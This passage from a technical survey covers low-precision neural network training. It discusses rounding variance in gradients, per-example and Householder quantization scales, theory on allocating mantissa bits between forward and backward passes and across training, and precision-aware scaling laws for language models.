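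There are no cross terms, because the error at each layer has mean zero given everything above it. Rounding at a layer disturbs the gradients of that layer and every layer below it, so rounding near the output affects more gradients than rounding near the input. In *FAST*, Zhang, McDanel and Kung (2021) trained a small image classifier with 3 mantissa bits in one half of its layers and 32-bit numbers in the other half. Consistent with this, the classifier did better when the low-precision half was nearer the input. They also changed the precision of weights and activations, so the result does not isolate the effect of rounding gradients.

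The usual rounding in 8-bit training maps the range R of a layer's whole gradient onto 2^b − 1 equal intervals, where b is the number of bits. For a batch of B examples with D numbers each, the rounding variance is at most

B·D·R²/(4·(2^b − 1)²).

Removing one bit raises this bound about fourfold, and going from 8 bits to 5 raises it by (255/31)², or 68-fold. The batch variance does not change, so removing the first few bits adds little to the total variance, but with further cuts rounding soon contributes most of it. In a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that 7 or more bits kept the rounding variance within 10% of the variance without rounding, and accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points. If 7 bits put the rounding variance at exactly 10%, 5 bits would put it at about 170%. Below 6 bits, accuracy dropped quickly and training eventually diverged.

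### Scales that fit the gradient

Much of this variance comes from a poor choice of scale. When a classifier is nearly always right, its gradient is close to zero on most examples and large on a few, and those few determine the grid spacing for all the examples. Chen and colleagues therefore gave each example its own scale, which replaces B·R² in the bound with the sum of the examples' squared ranges. If one example in a batch of 128 has range 1 and the others have range 0.01, the bound falls by a factor of 126.

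Their other quantizer also uses the bits otherwise wasted on near-zero examples. It sorts the examples into groups with one large gradient each and applies a Householder reflection, a rotation-like transformation that spreads the large gradient evenly over the N members of its group. Every entry of the large gradient shrinks by a factor of √N, so the grid can be √N times finer. After rounding, the inverse transformation restores the original arrangement. When all other gradients are zero, the variance is proportional to R²/N, compared with R² for one scale per example and N·R² for a single scale for all examples.

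In one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, with 8 bits, the measured variance was 0.0012 with a single scale, 0.000081 with one scale per example and 0.000014 with the Householder method. The Householder method's variance was 86 times smaller than the single scale's, a slightly larger reduction than three extra bits would give. The table gives the validation accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in percent. With unrounded gradients and the same 8-bit forward pass, the accuracy was 77.35.

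| Gradient bits | Single scale | Scale per example | Householder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.40 | 77.40 | 77.36 |
| 6 | 76.06 | 76.97 | 77.25 |
| 5 | 74.62 | 76.30 | 76.83 |
| 4 | diverged | 73.78 | 74.75 |

With 5 bits, the Householder method lost half a percentage point of accuracy, less than a single scale lost with 8 bits. This was the state of the art in 2020. NVFP4's group scales rely on the same principle.

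Stochastic rounding is still needed when gradients have local scales. The *FAST* experiments used block floating point with groups of 16. In a ResNet-18, exponents within a group varied much more for gradients than for weights or activations. With 2 to 4 mantissa bits, truncation rounds every number much smaller than the largest in its group to zero, while stochastic rounding preserves its value on average.

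### The direction of the noise

Two gradients with the same total variance can lead to very different final risks. With exactly stored weights, the earlier formula for averaged weights on a quadratic loss loses its rounding term and becomes

H(w̄ − w*) = (w₀ − w_T)/(ηT) − n̄,

where n̄ is the mean of the gradient noise. The term from the starting point soon fades. If the noise in each step has covariance C, then n̄ has covariance C/T, and the excess risk of the averaged weights is about

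tr(CH⁻¹)/(2T).

Because of the inverse of H, noise of a given variance adds more to the final risk in directions of low curvature, where the gradient is weak and corrects errors slowly. Label noise in exact SGD has covariance C = σ²H/B, because the gradient is the input times the prediction error. It adds σ²d/(2BT) to the final risk, whatever the spectrum of the data.

Suppose H = diag(1, 0.01) and the total variance is 1.01. Noise proportional to H gives tr(CH⁻¹) = 2. Noise with equal variance, 0.505, in each direction gives 0.505 × (1 + 100) = 51, about 25 times as much. At a small learning rate, the last iterate's excess risk is the same for both kinds of noise, because it settles at η·tr(C)/4, which depends only on the total variance. The advantage of noise proportional to H appears only after averaging, and only in runs much longer than 1/(ηh) steps, which is 10,000 steps for h = 0.01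 and η = 0.01.

For SGD with unbiased gradient compression, Philippenko and Dieuleveut (2023) prove a bound in *Compressed and distributed least-squares regression* with leading term tr(CH⁻¹)/(2T), where T is the planned length of the run. Rounding can send two nearly equal gradients to different grid points, so the noise does not fade smoothly as the weights approach the optimum. This adds terms to the bound that depend on the smallest curvature μ. The largest of these is proportional to √η/(μT), and it becomes negligible in long runs if the learning rate η is set in proportion to T^(-2/5).

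A small example shows how rounding changes the shape of the noise. Let the inputs be (±1, ±0.1) with independent random signs, so that H = diag(1, 0.01), and let the label noise have variance 1. Rounding with a single QSGD level changes the magnitude of the second entry from 0.1 to either 0 or 1.005, the length of the input, with about a 10% chance of the larger value. This raises the entry's mean square tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, in the direction where H is smallest, and tr(CH⁻¹) rises from 2 to 11. A method that skips 59% of the steps at random and multiplies the gradient by 2.4 in the others satisfies the same worst-case variance bound. It has more than twice the total noise of rounding, but its noise covariance C stays proportional to H, so tr(CH⁻¹) is only 4.8.

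Philippenko and Dieuleveut compared six such methods on synthetic data with 100 inputs and eigenvalues falling as i^(-4). All six had the same worst-case variance, but their values of tr(CH⁻¹) differed by several orders of magnitude. In runs of ten million steps with correlated inputs, only random skipping of whole steps kept improving at the expected rate. The others levelled off, and using the smaller learning rate T^(-2/5) cut their excess loss about a hundredfold. When eigenvalues fell only as 1/i, all methods improved at the same rate and differed by constant factors. On two real datasets with inputs scaled to equal variance, rounding with 8 or 16 levels did about as well as skipping and better than the remaining methods, which drop or mix coordinates.

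### What a larger batch can reduce

If each example's backward signal has its own independent rounding error, the errors average out over the batch as sampling noise does. *Training with Fewer Bits* (Liu, Andronic and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this. It keeps forward-pass activations in high precision, uses one rounded copy of the weights in both passes, and stochastically rounds the activations and signals used in the backward pass for every example. The proof assumes a new random number for each rounding. If examples shared random numbers, their errors would be correlated and would average out more slowly as the batch grows.

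For a loss with curvature at most λ and a learning rate of at most 1/(4λ), they prove

(1/T)·Σₜ E‖∇L(wₜ)‖² ≤ 4(L(w₀) − L_min)/(ηT) + (2 + 4ηλ)·β² + 2ηλ·(σ_S² + σ_Q²)/B.

Here σ_S² is the sampling variance of one example's gradient, σ_Q² is its rounding variance, and β bounds the change in the gradient caused by rounding the weights. β is λ√d·Δ/2 for nearest rounding and twice that for stochastic rounding. A larger batch shrinks the last term but does not change β, because the gradients of all examples in a batch are computed at the same rounded weights.

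The bound treats both stochastic and nearest rounding of the weights as a lasting bias, which is too pessimistic for stochastic rounding. On a quadratic loss, the high-precision copy of the weights averages stochastic rounding errors over successive steps, so a longer run or a lower learning rate reduces their effect, but a larger batch does not. Errors from nearest rounding can persist, and the effect of changing curvature can too.

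Removing one bit from the backward pass roughly quadruples σ_Q², so a batch four times as large always compensates. A smaller increase is enough when sampling noise dominates. If the rounding variance was 10% of the sampling variance before the bit was removed, the batch has to grow by 27%, and if the two were equal, by a factor of 2.5. These figures assume the same number of steps, so the larger batch also uses more data. With a fixed amount of data, a larger batch means fewer steps, and the noise term for averaged weights, which depends on the product BT, does not improve. The extra rounding noise then leads to a higher loss unless more data is used.

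The measurements are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. In a small image classifier, larger batches reduced the final gradient norm under stochastic rounding but not under nearest rounding. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, for 100 steps on grade-school math problems. The table shows the share of problems the model solved afterwards at each batch size.

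| Mantissa bits in the backward pass | Batch 8 | Batch 16 | Batch 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.0% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 27.5% | 34.5% |
| 2 | 26.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% |

In every case, doubling the batch size more than made up for using one fewer bit. But every run had the same number of steps, so a run with batches of 32 used four times as many examples as one with batches of 8. The table has no run with exact gradients, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra data. These were also short fine-tuning runs, so they provide little evidence about training a language model from scratch.

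The effect of an error on the last iterate fades over about 1/(ηh) steps, so noise early in a run does less harm than the same noise at the end. Consistent with this, *FAST* reports that a ResNet-20 trained with 3 mantissa bits for the first half of the run and 32-bit numbers for the second half did better than one trained in the opposite order.

### Rounding the update instead

Ozkara and colleagues applied stochastic rounding one step later, when the optimizer subtracts the update from weights stored in bfloat16. The learning rate no longer multiplies this error, so it behaves like the error of stored weights. They analyse Adam without momentum and with exact gradients. With R the largest possible gradient entry, β₂ Adam's averaging constant and Δ the largest grid spacing, rounding adds to the bound on the mean squared gradient a term that does not shrink with training, approximately

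R·d·Δ·λ.

Adam's own bound also has a gap that does not shrink, part of which is about 2R·d·η·λ, so the rounding term is small by comparison if Δ is well below the learning rate. Near 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, which is below the learning rates of 0.0004 to 0.0007 in the experiments. Near 1, the spacing is 0.0078, more than ten times those rates, so the condition fails for the largest weights.

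Nearest rounding doubles the rounding term in the upper bound and adds another term of about √(1 − β₂)·d·(RΔ + λΔ²)/η, which grows as the learning rate falls. A larger upper bound does not prove a larger error, but the growth with 1/η matches the stalling under nearest rounding described earlier.

Stochastic rounding can also lengthen training when updates are small. In a one-weight example with a linear loss, Ozkara and colleagues let the learning rate decay to 0.00001. Training took 4,600 steps in 32 bits and an average of 7,700 with stochastic rounding in bfloat16. When the learning rate decayed only to 0.00005, stochastic rounding also took about 4,600 steps. They therefore tuned the learning rate separately for each method when they trained language models on 20 to 49 billion tokens. The table shows validation perplexity, where lower is better. "Mixed" means bfloat16 multiplications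 with 32-bit weights, and "nearest" means bfloat16 throughout with nearest rounding.

| Parameters | Stochastic | Mixed | Nearest | Learning rate, stochastic | Learning rate, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 14.07 | 14.45 | 16.38 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 |
| 770 million | 12.63 | 12.83 | 15.28 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.46 | 10.48 | 11.81 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.22 | 10.31 | 11.67 | 0.0005 | 0.0004 |
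| 6.7 billion | 10.05 | 10.11 | 11.64 | 0.00055 | 0.00036 |

Earlier studies that used one learning rate for both methods found that stochastic rounding did worse than mixed precision, with 7% higher perplexity for one model, but tuning the learning rate closed that gap. Stochastic rounding's advantage over mixed precision is 2.6% for the smallest model but only 0.6% for the largest, and it comes with a higher learning rate, at which mixed precision diverged for three of the five model sizes. Ozkara and colleagues conjecture that rounding noise stabilizes Adam by making successive gradients less correlated, but they support this only with a toy calculation. Stochastic rounding's advantage over nearest rounding is much clearer, at 11% to 17%.

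The largest model trained 1.54 times as fast as with the common form of mixed precision, which keeps many operations in 32 bits, but only 1.03 times as fast as with a form that keeps fewer. Machines must use the same random numbers when they round the update, or their copies of the weights drift apart. Gradients sent between machines, however, benefit from independent rounding errors.

### Adam and SGD with very noisy gradients

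Adam divides each step by the root of a running mean of squared gradients. If rounding quadruples that mean square, the step halves, much as if the learning rate had been halved. SGD applies the noise at full size unless the user lowers the learning rate. Adam should therefore tolerate coarse gradients better, but progress more slowly.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *1-Bit FQT*, tested an extreme case of this by fine-tuning image classifiers with one-bit weights, activations and gradients. With a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a one-bit version of the per-example quantizer failed to converge under SGD but worked under Adam. Their own method randomly discards most groups of gradient entries, keeps those with a large range more often, and uses four bits for the quarter that remains. It scales up the remaining entries to keep the gradient unbiased. This lowered the variance enough for SGD to converge,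 with a modest loss of accuracy relative to Adam.

They also prove upper bounds on the excess loss for convex losses, which grow with the variance of the gradient under SGD and only with its standard deviation under Adam. The comparison is weak evidence, weaker than the experiments, because these are only upper bounds and they never go to zero. The classical analysis of SGD, with the same assumptions and the same learning rate falling as 1/√t, gives an average excess loss that does go to zero.

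Even with Adam, one-bit gradients reduced accuracy. Across six datasets, a ResNet-18 averaged 66.1% accuracy with 32-bit gradients, 60.5% with the new one-bit method and 54.0% with one-bit rounding per example. On two of the datasets, which contain pictures of flowers and pets, the new method lost less than one percentage point. All these runs started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, and Gao and colleagues report that their method does not succeed in training from scratch.

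## Where and when to spend bits under a fixed compute budget

Rounding reduces the compute needed for each training step, which leaves room for more steps or a larger model. A rounded run can therefore end with a lower risk than an exact run that uses the same total compute, even though rounding adds error at every step. The outcome depends on which numbers lose bits, when in training they lose them, and how many bits remain. Wang and Mahoney work this out for a regression model simple enough that their upper and lower bounds on the risk match up to constant factors.

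### The model and the main theorem

The setting is again regression on M features that a fixed random matrix produces from the d inputs. The inputs are Gaussian, with covariance eigenvalues that fall like j^(-a). SGD starts from zero and uses fresh examples at every step. Each step rounds the feature vector twice, with independent random numbers. The forward copy, with p_f mantissa bits, produces the prediction. The backward copy, with p_b bits, multiplies the prediction error to give the gradient. The rounding errors have strengths ε_f = 4^(-p_f) and ε_b = 4^(-p_b), where zero means exact arithmetic.

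All other numbers, including the weights, stay exact, and the format's exponent has no upper or lower limit. The theory therefore leaves out stalling, the error floor of stored weights, clipping, and the shrinkage from using one rounded copy in both passes.

Because the two copies are unbiased and independent, the expected weights after every step equal those of an exact run, and rounding only adds variance. Wang and Mahoney prove that this variance never lowers the expected risk at a fixed model size, learning rate and number of steps.

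Their Theorem 1 covers any schedule of learning rates and precisions chosen before training. It splits the risk into the risk of the exact run and an extra amount from rounding, and it bounds both from above and below by explicit sums. In the sum for rounding, step u contributes the product of three factors:

- ηᵤ²/B, the squared learning rate over the batch size
- the variance of the rounding noise at that step
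- a factor for how much of an error made at step u still affects the output.

Further terms cover pairs of steps in which an error at one step enlarges the error at a later one.

For the last iterate, the third factor depends on x, the sum of the learning rates after step u. The factor is (1 + 2x)^(1/a − 2) for forward errors and (1 + 2x)^(1/a − 1) for backward errors. With a = 2 and x = 12, it has fallen to 1/125 for a forward error but only to 1/5 for a backward error. For averaged weights, the factor is the sum of the same kind of expression over all pairs of iterates after step u, divided by T². An error made near the end enters few pairs, so its factor is small.

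The theorem holds with probability approaching 1 as M grows. It requires the learning rate η and the ratio η/B to be small enough, and the total learning rate τ = ηT to be at most M^a, which is roughly what SGD needs to learn every direction that M features can represent. The constants between the upper and lower bounds do not depend on M, T, B or the precision, so the theorem determines how the risk scales but not its actual value.

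### What each rounding error adds

With a constant learning rate and constant precision, the sums reduce to short formulas. Let r = σ² + M^(1-b) + τ^(-(b-1)/a) be the approximate mean squared prediction error, where b describes how fast the target's dependence on successive inputs fades. Up to constant factors, rounding adds to the risk of the last iterate

(η/B)·[ (ε_f/M)·τ^((a-b+1)/a) + (ε_b/M)·r·τ^(1/a) + (η/B)·(ε_f·ε_b/M)·r·τ ],

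and to the risk of the averaged weights

(η/B)·[ (ε_f/M)·τ^((2-b)/a) + (ε_b/M)·r·τ^(1/a) + (ε_f·ε_b/M²)·τ^((a-b+2)/a) ].

The table compares these terms with those of exact training for a = 2 and b = 3/2, the values used in the simulations. The comparison is for large M and τ, where r is close to the label noise σ².

| Source of risk | Last iterate | Averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Model too small | M^(-1/2) | M^(-1/2) |
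| Stopping early | τ^(-1/4) | τ^(-1/4) |
| Batch noise | (η/B)·σ² | (η/B)·σ²·τ^(-1/2) |
| Forward rounding | (η/B)·ε_f·τ^(3/4)/M | (η/B)·ε_f·τ^(1/4)/M |
| Backward rounding | (η/B)·ε_b·σ²·τ^(1/2)/M | (η/B)·ε_b·σ²·τ^(1/2)/M |
| Both together | (η/B)²·ε_f·ε_b·σ²·τ/M | (η/B)·ε_f·ε_b·τ^(5/4)/M² |

The forward term grows with the size of the weights. Every feature mixes all the inputs, so the features have about the same variance, of order 1/M. Rounding them adds an error of variance about ε_f·‖w‖²/M to the prediction, where w is the weight vector. After a total learning rate of τ, SGD has learned about τ^(1/a) directions. The squared weight along the j-th direction is about j^(a-b), because directions in which the data vary little need large weights. Adding these up gives ‖w‖² ≈ τ^((a-b+1)/a), so the error from forward rounding grows as the model learns.

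This error acts like extra label noise, so the gradient noise it adds has covariance proportional to the feature covariance. Averaging reduces this noise by the same factor as ordinary batch noise, 1/√τ for a = 2.

A backward error multiplies the prediction error instead, and since the features have similar variances, its noise is about equally strong in every direction. It adds the same amount to the last iterate's risk in each of the τ^(1/a) directions that SGD has reached. Averaging reduces the noise in a direction of curvature h by a factor of about hτ. For a = 2, hτ is 4 or less in half of these directions, so averaging barely helps there. The backward-error term is therefore the same in both columns.

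When the computer rounds both copies, the forward and backward errors interact. Backward noise makes the weights move randomly along weak directions, which lengthens w and increases later forward errors. This produces the joint term for the last iterate. In the averaged weights, the main interaction is the product of the forward and backward errors from the same step. The noise from this product is again equally strong in all directions, so averaging does not remove it.

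### Where: forward or backward

Suppose the run lasts until τ = M^a and only the forward copy or only the backward copy is rounded, with the same number of bits in either case. Forward rounding then adds M^(a-b)/(σ² + M^(1-b)) times as much risk to the last iterate as backward rounding does. For averaged weights, the ratio is M^(1-b)/(σ² + M^(1-b)). With a = 2, b = 3/2 and fixed label noise, the first ratio grows like √M and the second shrinks like 1/√M, so forward bits matter more for the last iterate and backward bits matter more for the average.

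With five mantissa bits to divide between the forward and backward passes, the joint error is the same for every split because it depends on ε_f·ε_b = 4^(-(p_f + p_b)). The best split therefore depends only on the separate forward and backward errors. Four forward bits and one backward bit beat three and two if the ratio of forward to backward error, at equal bits, is above 16. Two forward and three backward bits are best if that ratio is between 1/16 and 1. For M = 128 and σ² = 0.1, the formulas give ratios of 60 for the last iterate and 0.47 for the averaged weights, with all hidden constants set to 1. Wang and Mahoney simulated the four splits with at least one bit on each side at this model size. As these ratios predict, the best split was (4, 1) for the last iterate and (2, 3) for the averaged weights.

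Backward rounding alone never does much harm to the last iterate, because the batch noise there persists and hides its effect. Backward rounding adds at most a constant multiple of ε_b times the exact risk, whatever the model size.

Developers of language models normally use the last iterate. In keeping with the theory, Kim and colleagues found that rounding only the forward pass of a 430-million-parameter model to 4 bits raised the final loss more than rounding only the backward pass. However, their forward pass also rounds the weights deterministically, which the theory does not cover.

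### When: early or late in training

Now suppose that one copy is exact and that the other has a fixed total of mantissa bits to spread over the steps. The extra risk is Σᵤ Aᵤ·4^(-pᵤ), where pᵤ is the number of bits at step u and Aᵤ collects the other factors from the theorem. The best allocation is

pᵤ = log₄(Aᵤ/λ), or zero where this is negative,

with λ chosen so that the bits add up to the total. Every step that gets any bits then contributes the same amount of risk, and a step whose errors matter four times as much gets one more bit.

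The effect of a rounding error on the last iterate fades over later steps, so late steps should get more bits. With a = 2, if the learning rates after a given step sum to 127.5, the fading factor for backward errors is 1/16, and that step should get two bits fewer than the final step. For forward errors the factor is 1/4096, so the step should get six bits fewer, if the weights stay about the same size in between.

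For averaged weights, the order reverses for backward rounding because an early error persists along the weak directions and enters nearly all later iterates, while an error near the end enters only a few. With a = 2, the factor Aᵤ is roughly proportional to the number of remaining steps to the power 3/2. Compared with the first step, a step halfway through the run should therefore get about 0.75 bits fewer, and a step three quarters of the way through should get 1.5 bits fewer. Forward rounding follows neither pattern, because the weights grow during training while later errors enter fewer iterates. For a = 2 and b = 3/2, forward errors are most harmful about 60% of the way through.

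Such schedules can reduce backward rounding error only modestly. In a long run, the ideal allocation lowers this error by about 44% for averaged weights and 18% for the last iterate, compared with spreading the same bits evenly. Real formats need whole bits, and rounding the ideal numbers down can raise the error up to fourfold. A better method assigns one bit at a time, always to the step where it lowers the error most. Wang and Mahoney prove that this method is optimal for whole bits.

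They tested whether to use more bits early or late in training, with M = 128 over 31,715 steps, using three bits in one half of the run and one bit in the other. Using more bits late gave a lower error in the last iterate for both forward and backward rounding, while using more backward bits early gave a lower error in the averaged weights. The formulas predict that choosing the wrong order roughly doubles the backward rounding error in the last iterate, multiplies it by 3.7 in the averaged weights, and multiplies the forward rounding error in the last iterate by about 15.

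Large language models show a similar pattern. Agrusa and colleagues found that the loss gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training widened in the final phase, when the learning rate decays. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA researchers switched the forward pass of a 12-billion-parameter model to higher precision for the last 18% of training, which cut the loss gap from 1.5% to 0.5%. Switching the backward pass did not produce a similar gain.

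### The learning-rate schedule

The same fading factors determine how the learning rate should fall over a run. For the last iterate, the noise from step u adds ηᵤ² times a factor K(x) to the risk, where x is again the total learning rate still to come. If the total τ is fixed, the best rate at each moment is proportional to 1/√K(x), up to a cap that keeps training stable. The run should therefore take large steps while there is still time for the noise to fade. In exact arithmetic this gives

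η ∝ (1 + 2x)^(1 − 1/(2a)),

which for a = 2 means that the rate falls roughly as the cube of the remaining number of steps.

Backward noise fades more slowly, so it weakens the case for large early steps. The best rate is then the exact one divided by

√(1 + ε_b·(1 + 2x)/M).

For M = 32, one backward bit and x = 512, the divisor is 3. It approaches 1 toward the end of the run, so the precision-aware schedule is flatter than the one for exact arithmetic. If the ε_b term under the root is small from the start, the exact-arithmetic schedule is still a good choice.

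In Wang and Mahoney's test, the precision-aware schedule ended with a slightly higher risk than the schedule for exact arithmetic, and the difference shrank with more backward bits. They trained models with M = 32 for 4,096 steps, tuned the total learning rate separately for each schedule, and compared the two on eight new problems with 64 runs each. Their theorem guarantees only that the precision-aware schedule comes within a constant factor of the best one, and the test did not meet the theorem's conditions. So far there is no evidence for changing the schedule because of rounding, even where the formula calls for a threefold change.

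### How many: bits and model size

A natural target is to keep the extra risk from rounding below a fixed fraction of the exact risk, such as 1%. For averaged weights in a run with τ = M^a, the exact risk falls like M^(1-b) as the model grows, while the backward rounding error stays at about (η/B)·ε_b·σ². To keep up, ε_b has to fall at the same rate as the risk, which requires

p_b ≥ (b − 1)·log₄ M + a constant.

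With b = 3/2, a model 16 times as wide needs about one more backward bit.

The joint error also requires p_f + p_b to grow by at least (a − 1)·log₄ M. For a = 2, a model 16 times as wide needs at least two more bits in total. The second bit can go to either copy, so forward precision can stay fixed if backward precision grows by two bits.

For the last iterate, batch noise keeps the exact risk from falling, and a fixed number of backward bits would be enough if the forward copy were exact. Forward precision must grow by (a − b)·log₄ M, which is one bit per 16-fold increase in width for these exponents. The requirement on the total number of bits is the same as for the averaged iterate.

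The next table shows the fewest mantissa bits, from one to four, with which the last iterate met each target. Both copies used the same number of bits. Wang and Mahoney trained longer for larger M, so that τ stayed close to M².

| Allowed increase in risk | M = 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | more than 4 | more than 4 |

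The number of bits required rises slowly with model size, in line with the formula. The accuracy target matters more, since making it ten times as strict adds about log₄ 10 ≈ 1.7 bits. These small bit counts depend on exact weights and an unlimited exponent range, so they are a poor guide to how wide a real format must be.

### How far a larger budget lowers the risk

Choosing the model size and run length under a fixed budget requires an estimate of the compute each step uses. Wang and Mahoney count B·M units for each of the two feature computations, multiplied in their simulations by (p + 9)/16 for p mantissa bits. They give exact arithmetic a factor of 1, the same as seven mantissa bits, so a step with one mantissa bit in both feature computations uses 62.5% of the compute of an exact step. For a fixed precision, learning rate and batch size, the total compute F is proportional to M·τ,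 so a wider model means a shorter run.

In exact arithmetic with averaged weights, the risk is roughly M^(1-b) + τ^(-(b-1)/a). The two terms balance when τ = M^a, which makes F proportional to M^(a+1). The best achievable risk therefore falls as F^(-(b-1)/(a+1)), which is F^(-1/6) for a = 2 and b = 3/2. Rounding only the forward copy does not change this exponent.

With backward rounding, the error (η/B)·ε_b·σ²·τ^(1/a)/M must not exceed τ^(-(b-1)/a), so M must be at least of order τ^(b/a). This is a wider model than exact training needs, which means a shorter run for the same compute budget. The risk then falls as F^(-(b-1)/(a+b)), or F^(-1/7).

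Rounding both copies brings in the theorem's remaining condition, which says that

(η/B)·ε_f·ε_b·τ/M

must stay below a constant. Forward errors are proportional to the size of the weights, and when a forward error multiplies a backward error, the weights grow in random directions. That growth makes the next forward errors larger, and the condition keeps this loop from running away. It forces M to grow in proportion to τ, which gives F^(-(b-1)/(2a)), or F^(-1/8).

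The last iterate has its own exponents because its batch noise does not fade, so the ratio η/B has to shrink as the budget grows. The table gives the best exponents for a = 2 and b = 3/2 and the factor by which a thousandfold larger budget reduces the risk.

| Rounded copies | Exponent, averaged weights | Cut in risk | Exponent, last iterate | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 | 3.2 | 1/7 | 2.7 |
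| Forward only | 1/6 | 3.2 | 1/8 | 2.4 |
| Backward only | 1/7 | 2.7 | 1/7 | 2.7 |
| Both | 1/8 | 2.4 | 1/8 | 2.4 |

So a fixed number of bits, even one mantissa bit, need not leave an error floor as long as the model and the run grow together. Rounding does change the best way to split compute between them. For averaged weights in exact arithmetic, a budget 1,000 times as large is best spent on a model 10 times as wide and a run 100 times as long. With both copies rounded, it is best spent on a model 32 times as wide and a run 32 times as long.

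The exponent 1/8 for averaged weights is probably too pessimistic, because it follows from the theorem's condition. That condition is sufficient, and Wang and Mahoney do not claim that its threshold is sharp. If the risk formula also held outside the condition, M would only have to grow like τ^(3/4), and the exponent would be 1/7. In simulations with one bit in both copies, the risk did fall faster than F^(-1/8), but those simulations ran to about τ = 8M², well beyond the theorem's limit of M², so they neither confirm nor refute the exponent.

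Precision can also grow with the compute budget. If the number of mantissa bits rises in proportion to log M, the risk falls as (F/log F)^(-1/6), almost as fast as in exact arithmetic. But this compute model counts arithmetic with more than seven mantissa bits as using more compute than exact arithmetic, so the result shows only that low precision need not become the bottleneck. The scaling law that Kim and colleagues fitted to language models also predicts that the best precision rises with the compute budget.

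### When fewer bits give a lower risk

The exponents describe very large budgets. At a given budget, a lower-precision run can win even if its exponent is worse. Take two runs with the same model size, learning rate and batch size and the same budget, one with low precision and T_L steps, the other with high precision and T_H steps. Let R(T) be the risk of an exact run of T steps, and let δ_L and δ_H be the extra risks from rounding. The low-precision run has the lower risk exactly when

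δ_L − δ_H < R(T_H) − R(T_L).

The left side is the additional rounding error, and the right side is the gain from the additional steps in exact arithmetic. If the two runs also differ in model size, the comparison is between their full risks, each at that run's model size and training length.

Wang and Mahoney searched for the best model size and run length at one budget, with 1,024 inputs, a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.2. Each risk in the table is computed with averaged weights and is the mean over three random feature matrices.

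| Mantissa bits (forward, backward) | Model size M | Steps T | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, exact | 176 | 19,362 | 0.1100 |
| 1, exact | 176 | 23,831 | 0.1051 |
| Exact, 1 | 176 | 23,831 | 0.1051 |
| 1, 1 | 192 | 28,398 | 0.0993 |

With one bit in both copies, the same budget allowed a 9% wider model and 47% more steps, and the risk was 9.7% lower. The lower compute per step is equivalent to a budget 1.6 times as large, which by the F^(-1/6) law should lower the risk of exact training by 7.5%. Rounding therefore raised the risk very little here. With hidden constants set to 1, the formulas put the rounding error at less than 1% of the risk, because η/B was only 0.006. A larger learning rate or a smaller batch would raise the rounding error in proportion.

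The advantage persisted when training reused its data. With M fixed at 256 and two bits in both copies, the averaged weights had about 5% lower risk than exact training at the same budget limit, both with fresh data and with a fixed set of 2,048 or 16,384 examples. The rounded run took 9,961 steps and the exact run took 8,192. By the τ^(-1/4) law, the additional steps should lower the early-stopping error by 4.8%, so the gain is again about what they alone would bring. The comparison slightly understates the rounded run's advantage because that run used only 84% of the budget, as the researchers saved results only at certain steps.

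These gains depend on the compute model, which assumes that computing with a feature takes work linear in the number of bits and leaves out the work of producing the features. Multiplying the inputs by the random matrix takes about M·d operations per example, far more than the M operations that the model counts. Including that work could change the exponents as well as the gains. The simulations also did not measure the resources used on actual hardware, which depend on memory traffic and on which formats a chip supports as well.

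## Measured losses when neural networks are trained in low precision

No theorem gives the final loss of a language model, so researchers estimate it from experiments. They train a few hundred small models of different sizes, on different amounts of text and in different number formats, and fit a formula to the losses on text the models have not seen. Most start from the Chinchilla law of 2022, named after a language model:

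L = A·M^(-α) + C·N^(-β) + E

Here M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are fitted constants. Researchers disagree about where precision enters this formula, and its place there determines whether more parameters and training tokens can make up for coarse rounding.

### Rounding as a loss of parameters

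Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted 465 runs, mostly of models with 30 to 220 million parameters trained on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens. They rounded the forward pass, mainly to integers of 3 to 12 bits, and left the backward pass exact. Rounding the weights, the activations and the attention cache (the keys and values that a transformer stores for each token) had nearly independent effects. With P bits for all three, the model behaves as if it had only a share

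f(P) = (1 − e^(-P/γ))³

of its parameters, where γ is another fitted constant.

Suppose the compute of a run is proportional to M·N·P. The loss depends only on N and the effective size M·f(P), and the compute is proportional to their product times P/f(P). The best precision therefore minimizes P/f(P), whatever the compute budget. Kumar and colleagues put the optimum at 7 to 8 bits, which corresponds to a γ of about 4. The effective share f(P) is then 25% at 4 bits, 65% at 8 bits and 95% at 16 bits. Reaching a given loss takes about 28% more compute at 4 bits than at the optimum, and 37% more at 16 bits.

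When the model size is fixed in advance, the best precision P grows roughly with the logarithm of the compute budget. Additional compute can then go only into more data or more bits, and only more bits enlarge the effective model.

The optimum of 7 to 8 bits also depends on the rounding method. *QuEST* (2025) fits a separate share f to each precision and finds the best precision near 4 bits. Its method applies a Hadamard transform, which mixes the numbers in a group so that none is far larger than the rest, then picks the rounding scale with the lowest squared error. In later tests with a 4-bit format, the method kept a share of 0.65, which gives P/f = 6.2. An 8-bit format cannot get below 8 even if it loses nothing.

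### An error that grows with the data

Researchers at Tencent and three universities report in *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) that the formula of Kumar and colleagues fits floating-point runs poorly, especially at the lowest precisions. Their own law, which they call Capybara, keeps the Chinchilla formula and adds a penalty:

c·(N^β/M^α)·log₂G / ((k + ½)^3.2·(p + ½)^3.0)

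Here k is the number of exponent bits, p the number of mantissa bits, and G how many numbers share one scale. Exponent and mantissa bits matter about equally.

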